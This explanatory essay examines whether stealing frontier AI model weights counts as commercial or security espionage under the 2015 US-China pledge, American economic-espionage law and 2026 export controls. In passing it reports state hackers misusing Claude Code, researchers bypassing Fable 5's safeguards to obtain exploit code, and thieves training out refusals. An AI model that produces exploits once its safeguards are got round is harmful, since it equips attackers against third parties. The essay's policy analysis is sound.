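# Whether the theft of a frontier AI model could count as commercial rather than security espionage

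## What is the difference between commercial and security espionage?

Commercial espionage is the theft of business secrets, by or for a state, to give companies a competitive advantage. Security espionage is a state's secret collection of information to protect its security or strengthen its military or intelligence services. The same officers may do both, with the same tools and against the same company. The United States condemns commercial espionage but accepts security espionage as something states do to one another. China appeared to accept that distinction too, in a joint pledge by presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping in September 2015.

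The distinction is hard to apply to frontier AI models, which match or exceed the most capable models existing at the time. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, can run and alter it if they have enough hardware. A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without the weights by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Frontier models are dual-use, since a company could sell services built on a stolen copy and an army could use the same copy. Whether such a theft could count as commercial depends first on what the two governments promised.

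### The words of the 2015 pledge

Before the pledge, the United States alleged that state-sponsored Chinese hackers had stolen secrets worth hundreds of billions of dollars from Western firms. By August 2015 it was reportedly preparing sanctions, according to *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Until then, China had seemed to reject the American distinction between commercial and security espionage, on the grounds that whatever strengthens its economy ultimately serves its national security, according to Gary Brown and Christopher Yung's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* in The Diplomat. The pledge therefore looked like China's first acceptance of the distinction, and *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) described it that way to Congress.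 Two months after the pledge, the G20 leaders adopted nearly the same words at Antalya. The United States has since accused China of breaking the promise.

In the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on Xi's visit, the United States and China pledge that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial ...". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contains the same English sentence. The two sides therefore agree on the wording, but they have not defined any of the terms. The pledge is a political commitment and came with only a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue and a hotline, both concerned with requests for help against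 malicious cyber activity.

A government breaks the pledge not to "conduct or knowingly support" theft if it steals or knowingly helps a thief, but not if one of its citizens or companies steals without its involvement. Obama accepted this limit at the leaders' joint appearance, according to the Obama administration's transcript, *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama replied that he could not answer for every American either. He wanted governments not to sponsor such theft and to enforce the law against private thieves who come to their attention. Many cases between sponsorship and ignorance remain unclear. Telling a hacker which AI developer to attack is plainly support, while funding a laboratory that later turns out to have stolen a model probably is not, unless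 the officials who funded it knew. The G20 leaders left out "knowingly", which on its face makes their version stricter.

"Cyber-enabled" covers a break-in over a network. An employee who walks out with the weights on a drive is a doubtful case, since he uses a computer but doesn't break into anything. A sentence in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on economic relations, published the same day, partly closes this gap. In it, both countries affirm that states should not conduct or knowingly support misappropriation of intellectual property, with the same clause about intent but no mention of cyber means. This commitment is weaker because the governments affirm only what states "should not" do, whereas in the cyber sentence they agree on what neither government "will" do.

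The word "intent" matters most for AI. A government can break the pledge even if the stolen secret turns out to be useless, because nobody has to gain an actual advantage. A company can also profit from a state's theft without any breach, provided officials were not aiming at that profit. The text does not settle cases of mixed intent. Suppose officials steal a model because they want both a stronger army and a stronger AI industry. On a literal reading, they acted with the intent that the pledge forbids, whatever else they had in mind. An accused government would answer that "the intent" means the main one. The wording favors the literal reading, since the drafters did not write "sole" or "primary", but no court or arbiter exists to choose between the two, and whether stealing a dual-use file breaks the pledge depends almost entirely on which one applies.

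The phrase "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" identifies who must not benefit from the theft. Because it includes sectors, it covers a state that shares a stolen secret with a whole industry as well as one that gives it to a single favoured firm. It does not exclude state-owned companies, and help for such companies was part of the original American complaint. It does not cover an army, which is neither a company nor a commercial sector.

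Whether a theft breaks the pledge depends on its purpose, not on how secret or valuable the stolen thing is. A state can steal even the most valuable trade secret in the world without breaking the pledge, if it does so only for its air force. But it would break the pledge by hacking a steel company for its confidential price list in order to help a competing mill.

Neither leader explained how to tell the purposes apart. Obama told reporters that the ban concerned theft "for commercial advantage". Xi, in the interpreter's English, said that the two governments would not engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties", without specifying a purpose. Taken alone, Xi's version would also forbid stealing a missile design. The written sentence, which both governments published, is the better guide. Burke observes that both men tacitly accepted hacking for national security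 as normal behaviour. He suggests that their failure to explain the dividing line may be one reason the understanding decayed. Another possible reason is that Beijing never meant to keep it for long.

### Four combinations of actor and purpose

Whether a theft breaks the pledge therefore depends on whether a state is behind it and what the theft is for. The following grid shows the possible combinations.

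| | For commercial advantage | For security ends |
|---|---|---|
| **A state steals, or knowingly supports the thief** | Breaks the pledge. Example: an intelligence service hacks an AI developer and gives the weights to a domestic company so that it can win customers. | Does not break the pledge. Example: the same service takes the same weights to build tools for its own analysts. |
| **A private party steals, without a state's knowing support** | Does not break the pledge; ordinary crime. Example: an employee copies the weights to found a rival company. | Does not break the pledge; also a crime. Example: an engineer copies the weights on his own initiative, hoping to help his country's army. |

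Only theft that is both state-backed and commercial in purpose breaks the pledge. Whether the theft of a frontier model would break it depends on who stole the model and why. If a company stole it for itself, the theft is commercial in the everyday sense, but no government has broken the pledge. If a government stole it, that government could claim, truthfully or not, that it wanted the model for its security.

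These two escapes require different evidence. To show that a state was involved, investigators can look for its servers, officers or money. To show what the state wanted, they have to infer officials' intent from what happened to the model afterwards, unless they have an intercepted order. The apparent purpose of the theft may also change over time. A model that an intelligence service took for its analysts can end up in a company's product two years later, and the transfer alone would not prove that anyone intended it at the start.

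### What "economic espionage" means in American law

Commercial espionage is easily confused with economic espionage, which is a specific crime under American law. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 has two main offences, set out in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (section 1831) and in section 1832, on theft of trade secrets. Both make it a crime to knowingly steal a trade secret, copy or transmit one without authorisation, or receive one knowing that it was stolen, and both cover attempts and conspiracies. They differ in what else prosecutors must prove (Congressional Research Service, *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, 2024).

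| | Section 1831: economic espionage | Section 1832: trade-secret theft |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | A foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent | Anyone other than the owner |
| Thief's state of mind about the benefit | Intends it, or knows that it will follow | Intends it |
| Kind of benefit | Economic, reputational, strategic or tactical | Economic only |
| Injury to the owner | Not an element | Thief intends it, or knows that it will follow |
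| Link to commerce | None | The secret relates to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce |
| Longest prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
| Highest standard fine for a person | $5 million | $250,000 |

For both offences, a trade secret is information of almost any form that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it. Model weights that a developer keeps on guarded servers should easily meet this definition. The outputs that the developer sells to customers, which are what distillation uses, may not.

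Economic espionage and trade-secret theft differ in whether a foreign state benefits. This is a different test from the one in the pledge, as the term "foreign instrumentality" shows. The term covers any body, including a commercial firm, that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. An engineer who copies a developer's weights and takes them to a foreign company that wants to sell a chatbot has committed economic espionage if a foreign government owns the company and he knows it. If private investors own the company and no government dominates it, he has committed trade-secret theft, even though the purpose is commercial in both cases.

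An engineer who gives the weights to a foreign army falls under section 1831 even if nobody profits from them. Section 1832 may not apply to him, because it requires the thief to intend an economic benefit for someone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors. Under the statute's text alone, then, a conviction for economic espionage could fall in any of the grid's four squares, because the thief could be a spy or a private opportunist and the benefit could be military or commercial.

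Judges and prosecutors have read section 1831 somewhat more narrowly than its text. The commentary to *Economic Espionage*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, limits the instruction to cases with evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated. This reading would exclude most thieves who act alone, but not the commercial cases. Under the same commentary, "any manner of benefit" to the foreign state is enough, and a larger market share for a state-owned company is a benefit.

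People understandably associate economic espionage with security, because the U.S. Department of Justice does too. The department's *National Security*, a chapter of its current manual, lists economic espionage for a foreign government's benefit among national security matters, beside terrorism and export controls. Its charging policy, *Economic Espionage*, requires prosecutors to get approval from the head of the National Security Division before bringing a section 1831 charge, but only urges them to consult the department's computer-crime specialists about section 1832. These rules reflect the harm that the United States fears for itself, and a theft can hurt American security even if the thief only wanted customers. The 2015 pledge instead concerns the aims of the thief's country.

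A conviction under section 1832 also does not establish whether a theft was purely private or for a foreign state. Prosecutors may have suspected that the theft was for a foreign state but been unable to prove it.

### Five features of a theft

Nobody can observe purpose directly, so officials and commentators classify thefts by what they can observe. Five features recur in their arguments: the stolen object, the thief, the recipient, the victim, and the purpose.

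The stolen object is good evidence of the thief's purpose only when it has one plausible use. A torpedo design suggests that the theft was for a navy, and a paint formula suggests that it was for a paint company, but The Diplomat gives examples of thefts that serve both security and commercial ends. A state may steal weapons technology as traditional espionage, and the manufacturer that builds the weapon will still make money from it. A state may also steal medical or energy technology to help its companies, and thereby improve the care of wounded soldiers or reduce its dependence on foreign fuel.

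If the thief works for a military or intelligence service, a state is involved, but its aim could be either commercial or security-related. When the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014, it accused them of stealing for the benefit of Chinese companies, which is the conduct the pledge was meant to stop.

The recipient is stronger evidence of the type of espionage, because the pledge explicitly mentions companies and commercial sectors. If a stolen model goes only to a consumer software company, a claim that the state took it for defence is hard to believe. The inference is weaker if the company has state shareholders or military customers, or if the law compels it to help the intelligence services on request.

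The pledge does not mention who the victim is, though that influences most people's first reaction. When hackers took records from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, The Diplomat counted it as traditional espionage, and a government victim does suggest that. A corporate victim is weaker evidence of commercial espionage. The National Security Agency reportedly spied on the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, and the US government defends such collection on the basis of its purpose. An AI developer with defence contracts is both a company and a military supplier.

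Of the five, only purpose decides whether a theft counts as commercial under the pledge, and it is also the only one that outsiders must infer from the others. The two governments may also classify the same purpose differently. Burke suggests that Chinese leaders may regard the theft of dual-use technology as an act of national security and therefore not a breach of the pledge. He adds that during Donald Trump's first administration American officials began to merge economic security with national security in their policy towards China, which made the commercial category harder to define and gave Beijing a further justification for stealing.

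## Can one stolen model serve both a business and a military?

A company and an army can use the same stolen model at the same time without altering it, because model weights hold general abilities, such as writing software and analysing documents, rather than the design of one product. According to the research organisation RAND (2024), anyone who has the weights needs only two more things to use the model without restrictions or monitoring: enough computing power to run it, and its architecture, the structure into which the learned numbers fit. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. A rival building an equivalent model would instead have to gather the data, work out the methods and pay for the training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

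### What the holder of stolen weights can do

The uses of a stolen model differ mostly in how many chips they need. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, more than a single AI chip can hold in memory, so even light use requires a group of linked chips and engineers who can spread the model across them. Beyond this minimum, the model needs more chips as it does more work.

| Use | Hardware | Skill | Who might want it |
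|---|---|---|---|
| Selling access | Data centres that can serve many customers at once | Running a reliable online service, with sales and support | A company |
| Running it internally | Enough chips for the holder's own staff | Connecting the model to the holder's software and data | A company, a ministry or an army |
| Retraining it | More memory than running it, but far less computing than building it | Machine-learning engineers with suitable training examples | A company, a ministry or an army |
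| Training cheaper models on it | Chips to generate examples and to train the smaller model | Machine-learning engineers | A company, a ministry or an army |
| Studying it for weaknesses | A small group of chips | Specialists in attacks on AI models | A rival developer, or a state that wants to attack systems built on the model |
| Cyber operations | A small group of chips for each operation | Hackers who can enter a network and avoid detection | An intelligence or military service |
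| Intelligence analysis | Chips in proportion to the material collected | Analysts who can check the results | An intelligence or military service |

Selling access to a stolen model is plainly commercial, and intelligence analysis is usually a security use, but most other uses could be either. For example, a company might retrain the model to answer customers in their own language, while a weapons laboratory might retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, a possibility Banerjee raises in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short, informal essay on thieves' motives. Even a cyber operation is commercial if it is meant to get a competitor's price list for a domestic company.

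Banerjee expects thieves to learn little about building better models from the weights alone, because the weights don't reveal much besides the architecture. If the developer trained the model on internal documents, though, a thief could learn more by asking it about the developer's methods.

### Evidence from cyber tests and company accounts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In one range, The Last Ones, a model starts without any passwords and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10, according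 to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Later results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10 and a newer version of Mythos Preview at 6 of 10. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

By December, two newer OpenAI models had broken into a better-protected network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, so a security service with few chips could still make good use of a stolen model.

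AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results are a better guide to what a thief could do than to what OpenAI's customers can do. A thief with the weights can train out the refusals and run the model where its developer cannot monitor it.

These results call for some caution, because nobody was defending the network and a configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems directly, when AISI had meant them to break into outer machines first. AISI warns, in a passage quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, that a real attacker would also have to get in and outpace the defenders. Sceptics have also accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos can do, and some point out that GPT-5.5 does equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities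 overhyped?* (2026). But that comparison makes dual use a wider issue, because it means that more than one developer's model has these abilities.

State hackers have already used a commercial model for spying, if Anthropic's account is right. The company says that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and that a few attempts succeeded. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the episode appears in the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. Anthropic could detect the hackers because they were using its service, which they would not have needed if they had held the model's weights.

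The commercial value of such models is easier to document. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, and 11,900 of its customers each brought in at least $100,000. These figures cover the whole company, so they do not show what Mythos or any other single model earns. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a clearer example of one model being both a product and an attack tool. OpenAI launched it in mid-November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026), about two weeks before AISI published its results for the model.

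### Why a turbine blade or a paint pigment is easier to classify

A turbine blade is designed for one engine or a small family of engines, so a thief who takes the blade design for a fighter's engine probably wants it for an air force. The likely users of a process for making paint pigment are companies that make paint, plastics or paper. Either guess could be wrong, since an engine maker could apply lessons from a fighter to an airliner, and a navy could use the pigment in paint for its ships.

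Investigators can also look for the factory where a stolen industrial secret is used. The blade design requires casting furnaces and test rigs, and the pigment process requires a chemical plant. The owners and customers of these facilities can help show who is using the secret and for what. A stolen model runs in an ordinary data centre, which looks the same from outside whether the model is answering customers' questions or sorting intercepted messages.

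What a thief takes occasionally indicates the purpose of the theft. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from before the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, argues that the most attractive targets are internal models, including some that specialise in AI research. A thief who took a version tuned for cyber attacks instead of the developer's general model would probably be working for a security service. If the billing software and customer list were copied along with a model, the purpose would probably be commercial.

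### Could a thief with few chips still have a commercial motive?

Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen model. A state such as Russia has too few chips and too small an operation to match OpenAI's prices. If it stole an unreleased model, the developer could release its own best model and win the customers back. If Banerjee is right, a commercial motive looks less likely when the thief's country is short of chips.

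Anthropic's accounts support the point about scale. Its compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That implies a total of about $19 billion, against revenue of $33 billion. Offering the stolen model as a public service would also help the developer prove the theft. Banerjee notes that a developer can train a model to react to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a service it suspects of running a stolen copy.

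But a company can benefit from a stolen model without selling access to it. It could run the model for its own staff, which takes far fewer chips than serving the public, and develop its products faster than its competitors. Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees, says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. An AI developer with a stolen model could gain even more. Banerjee imagines a stolen internal model that speeds up AI research fivefold, and considers this a better reason for theft than selling access.

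Distillation also reduces the number of chips that a seller needs. The thief runs the large model long enough to generate training examples, trains a smaller model on them and sells access to that model, which costs much less to run per customer. The Cipher Brief notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has already transferred reasoning abilities from its R1 model to smaller models this way, and argues that Chinese companies could do the same with stolen American models and undercut the American developers. A rival can distil a public model without the weights, as some people accuse DeepSeek of doing with ChatGPT, so theft helps a rival most when the developer has not released the model or restricts access to it.

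Banerjee's argument about price also assumes that the thief competes directly with OpenAI. A company whose government keeps American developers out of the home market would not have to match their prices there.

A shortage of chips therefore makes one commercial plan unlikely but leaves others possible. How a government allocates scarce chips can also be evidence of a commercial motive. If it gives them to a company to run the stolen model for customers while its own analysts wait for chips, the government probably cares a good deal about the company's success.

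The speed at which other models catch up may limit a thief more than access to chips does. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the Astra results during 2027, according to Diario TI. Much of a stolen model's advantage may therefore disappear within a year, for both a company and a military.

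### Four rules for mixed motives

If officials wanted a model for both purposes, someone has to decide which purpose counts, and the 2015 pledge contains no rule for doing so. At least four are possible:

- Under an any-purpose rule, a theft is commercial if helping companies to compete was one of the thief's aims, however minor.
- Under a main-purpose rule, it is commercial only if that aim was more important than the others.
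- Under a but-for rule, it is commercial only if the theft would not have happened without the commercial aim.
- Under a later-use rule, it is commercial if a company actually uses the model to compete, whatever the thief intended.

The main-purpose and but-for rules can give opposite answers. Suppose officials care most about their companies' sales, but would have ordered the theft even if only the army benefited. The theft is commercial under the main-purpose rule and not under the but-for rule.

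Now suppose that a security service steals a model's weights and uses them for cyber work. Six months later it passes them to a cloud company, which sells access to the model. These facts are not enough to apply most of the rules, because they leave out what officials intended at the time of the theft. There are at least three possibilities:

- Afterthought: nobody considered helping a company until months after the theft.
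- Bonus: officials planned the transfer from the start, but would have stolen the model for cyber work alone.
- Condition: cyber work was the main aim, but the security service could not afford the operation until an industry ministry, which wanted the model for the cloud company, paid part of the cost.

| Rule | Afterthought | Bonus | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any purpose | Not commercial | Commercial | Commercial |
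| Main purpose | Not commercial | Not commercial | Not commercial |
| But-for | Not commercial | Not commercial | Commercial |
| Later use | Commercial once the company uses it | Commercial once the company uses it | Commercial once the company uses it |

The any-purpose rule fits the pledge best, because it matches the literal reading of "intent". But it would treat a military operation as commercial if one official who approved it also hoped to help industry. The main-purpose rule avoids this, but gives an accused government an easy defence, since cyber work is a believable main purpose for stealing almost any frontier model. The but-for rule is harder to abuse if there are records of who asked for the operation and who paid for it. Without those records, outsiders can only guess what the government would otherwise have done.

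The later-use rule would be the easiest for outsiders to apply, but it fits the pledge worst. In the afterthought case, it would turn security espionage into commercial espionage because of a decision made only after the theft. It would also excuse a service that stole a model for a company and then failed to deliver it, even though the pledge forbids that theft. Later use works better as evidence of intent. Even then, investigators would need to know what the cloud company was doing, since it might only be running the model on its own chips for the security service.

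The afterthought case also exposes a gap in the pledge, which covers only the theft. The theft is complete by the time the security service hands over the model, so officials could argue that they broke no promise by sharing what they already had. The cloud company might still be committing a crime under American law if it knew the model was stolen.

The six-month delay is weak evidence in either direction. Officials who had planned to help the cloud company had a reason to hurry, because open-weight models might soon catch up, but also a reason to wait, because the developer might recognise its model in a public service and close the hole the hackers had used. An order from before the theft naming the cloud company, or proof that its engineers had helped choose which model to steal, would be much stronger evidence.

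## Have governments made frontier models national-security assets?

American officials have treated frontier models as a national-security matter since 2023 but have imposed binding export controls on the models themselves only twice. They never enforced a January 2025 control on model weights, and they withdrew a June 2026 control on two Anthropic models after 18 days. Their other measures were a reporting duty, instructions to agencies, a voluntary scheme, a policy plan and a rule about chips.

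| Date | Act | Kind | What developers had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Reporting duty until January 2025 | Tell the government how they protected the weights of their largest models |
| October 2024 | National Security Memorandum on AI | Instructions to federal agencies | Nothing |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule | Binding control that nobody enforced | Get a licence before sending the most advanced unpublished weights abroad |
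| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Policy recommendations | Nothing |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive order on advanced AI | Voluntary scheme | Nothing, though they could offer the government early access to new models |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department letter to Anthropic | Binding control for 18 days | Anthropic alone had to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two models |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips | Binding control on chips | Nothing specific to their models |

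Some officials have used much stronger language than these acts suggest. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that on 30 June 2026 CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The comparison had no legal effect, and the next day Anthropic put one of its two restricted models back on sale to the public.

### From reporting duties to a control on weights

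President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the legal term "dual-use foundation model". It meant a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many settings, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyber attacks. The definition also covered serious risks to "national economic security" and public health, so a model could qualify without any military use.

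Under Biden's order, companies had to report who held the weights of any general model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 computing operations, and how those weights were protected physically and digitally. That threshold applied until the Commerce Department set a permanent one. The order did not require any particular level of protection or restrict sales. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

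In his National Security Memorandum of October 2024, Biden told intelligence agencies to focus more on foreign operations against American AI developers and to share what they learned with the companies. The memorandum also said that foreign states, besides supporting their own AI industries, almost certainly wanted to obtain American AI advances and repurpose them for their own national security.

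The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule added the unpublished weights of the most advanced AI models to the Commerce Department's export-control list as item 4E091. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the threshold was again 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights to any country, and officials would have presumed against granting one except for a list of favoured destinations. The rule also covered weights that a foreign developer had trained on certain American-controlled chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, said it did not believe any existing model met the criteria.

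The Commerce Department justified the rule by what hostile users might do with the models. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* lists the dangers the department named: chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, mass surveillance and human rights abuses. The list does not include losing customers to a foreign competitor.

The BIS rule did not cover published weights or the weights of any closed model trained with less computing power than the most powerful published one. A company's weights could therefore go from a controlled item to an ordinary trade secret because a competitor had published a model trained with more computing power.

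In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The formal rescission came in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), though lawyers often say that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. The rescinding rule states that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports.

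Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that defence, homeland-security and intelligence agencies help developers protect their work against hackers and disloyal employees. It also encouraged American developers to release open-weight models, so officials probably did not consider all advanced weights security assets. They more likely wanted to protect the models that developers had chosen to keep secret.

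### The order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme. Developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who would get it early, according to S&P Global (2026). A week later Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

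Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded on 12 June with an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The National Law Review calls the letter the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national-security reasons.

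Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item going to a "military-intelligence" use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

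The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company made several objections:

- Officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws.
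- The vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and other public models could find them.
- If the government applied the same standard to every developer, new releases would essentially stop.
- The government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute and based on technical facts.

Anthropic later tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these tests are right, China had no reason to steal Fable 5 for the specific ability that alarmed the US government, because a Chinese model already had it. The weights would still have been worth stealing for the model's other abilities. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. Fable 5 is the same model with more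 safeguards, but some of these are separate filtering systems that a thief who copied the weights could leave behind.

Administration officials gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said the workaround had opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, and a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. Both sides had an interest in their version, and the public evidence does not show which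 is right.

The legal basis was doubtful too. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends Fable 5 a question never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The essay suggests that the department might reply that users can distil the model, but finds that argument weak under the existing regulations. It considers access to the weights a much clearer case for export control. So even if a court had rejected the June letter, the department could probably still have restricted the export of weights, which are what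 a thief would most want.

Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, after what he described in a letter as "significant progress" in talks with the company, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his posts on X, in which he cited BIS's evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks" and said the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

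Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to report malicious activity and to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It restored access on 1 July.

The letter has influenced developers beyond its 18 days in force. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS could restrict the models of developers who ignore the voluntary scheme. By then OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Because "is informed" letters are confidential, another developer could be under a similar order without the public knowing.

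The most important export rule that followed has, since 19 November 2026, required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which only rank, filter or suggest products and content. The exception excludes any system that generates new content. BIS therefore treated some AI computing as harmless commerce, but not running a generative model, even for a purely commercial purpose such as selling a chatbot.

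### China and the United Kingdom

China's National Security Law of 2015 defines national security so broadly that it includes sustainable economic and social development, along with sovereignty and territorial integrity. Almost any valuable technology could fit this definition. China's binding controls are narrower. Companies need a licence to export technologies on a restricted list, and in 2020 the government added some AI technologies to it, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis. News outlets reported in 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States, and in January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China, complied with export-control law. Meanwhile, Chinese developers have continued to publish the weights of some of their best models. *Sovereign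 by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) warns that Beijing could restrict future generations of models.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which ran the cyber tests of Mythos and GPT-5.5. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyber attacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name gave the institute no power to block a release or tell a developer how to guard its weights, and developers still gave it access voluntarily. Britain's binding law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, covers ownership and requires buyers of companies in certain fields of AI to get the government's approval first.

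### Does stealing a security asset count as security espionage?

These designations suggest a simple argument that theft of a frontier model could never be commercial. The United States treats frontier models as a matter of national security, so stealing one is security espionage, which the 2015 pledge does not forbid.

The argument uses "security" in two senses. An American designation reflects what the United States fears losing, or what it fears others will do with the model, while the pledge depends on what the thief wanted. A rule based on the designation would therefore misclassify both of the following hypothetical thefts. If a Chinese intelligence service had copied the weights behind Fable 5 on 20 June 2026, while Lutnick's letter was in force, and passed them to a software company to help it win customers, the theft would have broken the pledge even though the model was under a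 national-security control. If the service had instead copied the weights on 5 July, after the control had ended, and kept them for its own hackers, the theft would have been security espionage.

Such a rule would also let American officials remove a company from the pledge's protection just by signing a letter about its models, and they would mostly do this to the companies whose secrets they most wanted to protect. Using the thief's own definition would be no better. China's legal concept of national security includes economic development, so the pledge would forbid almost nothing, because helping a Chinese company grow contributes to that development.

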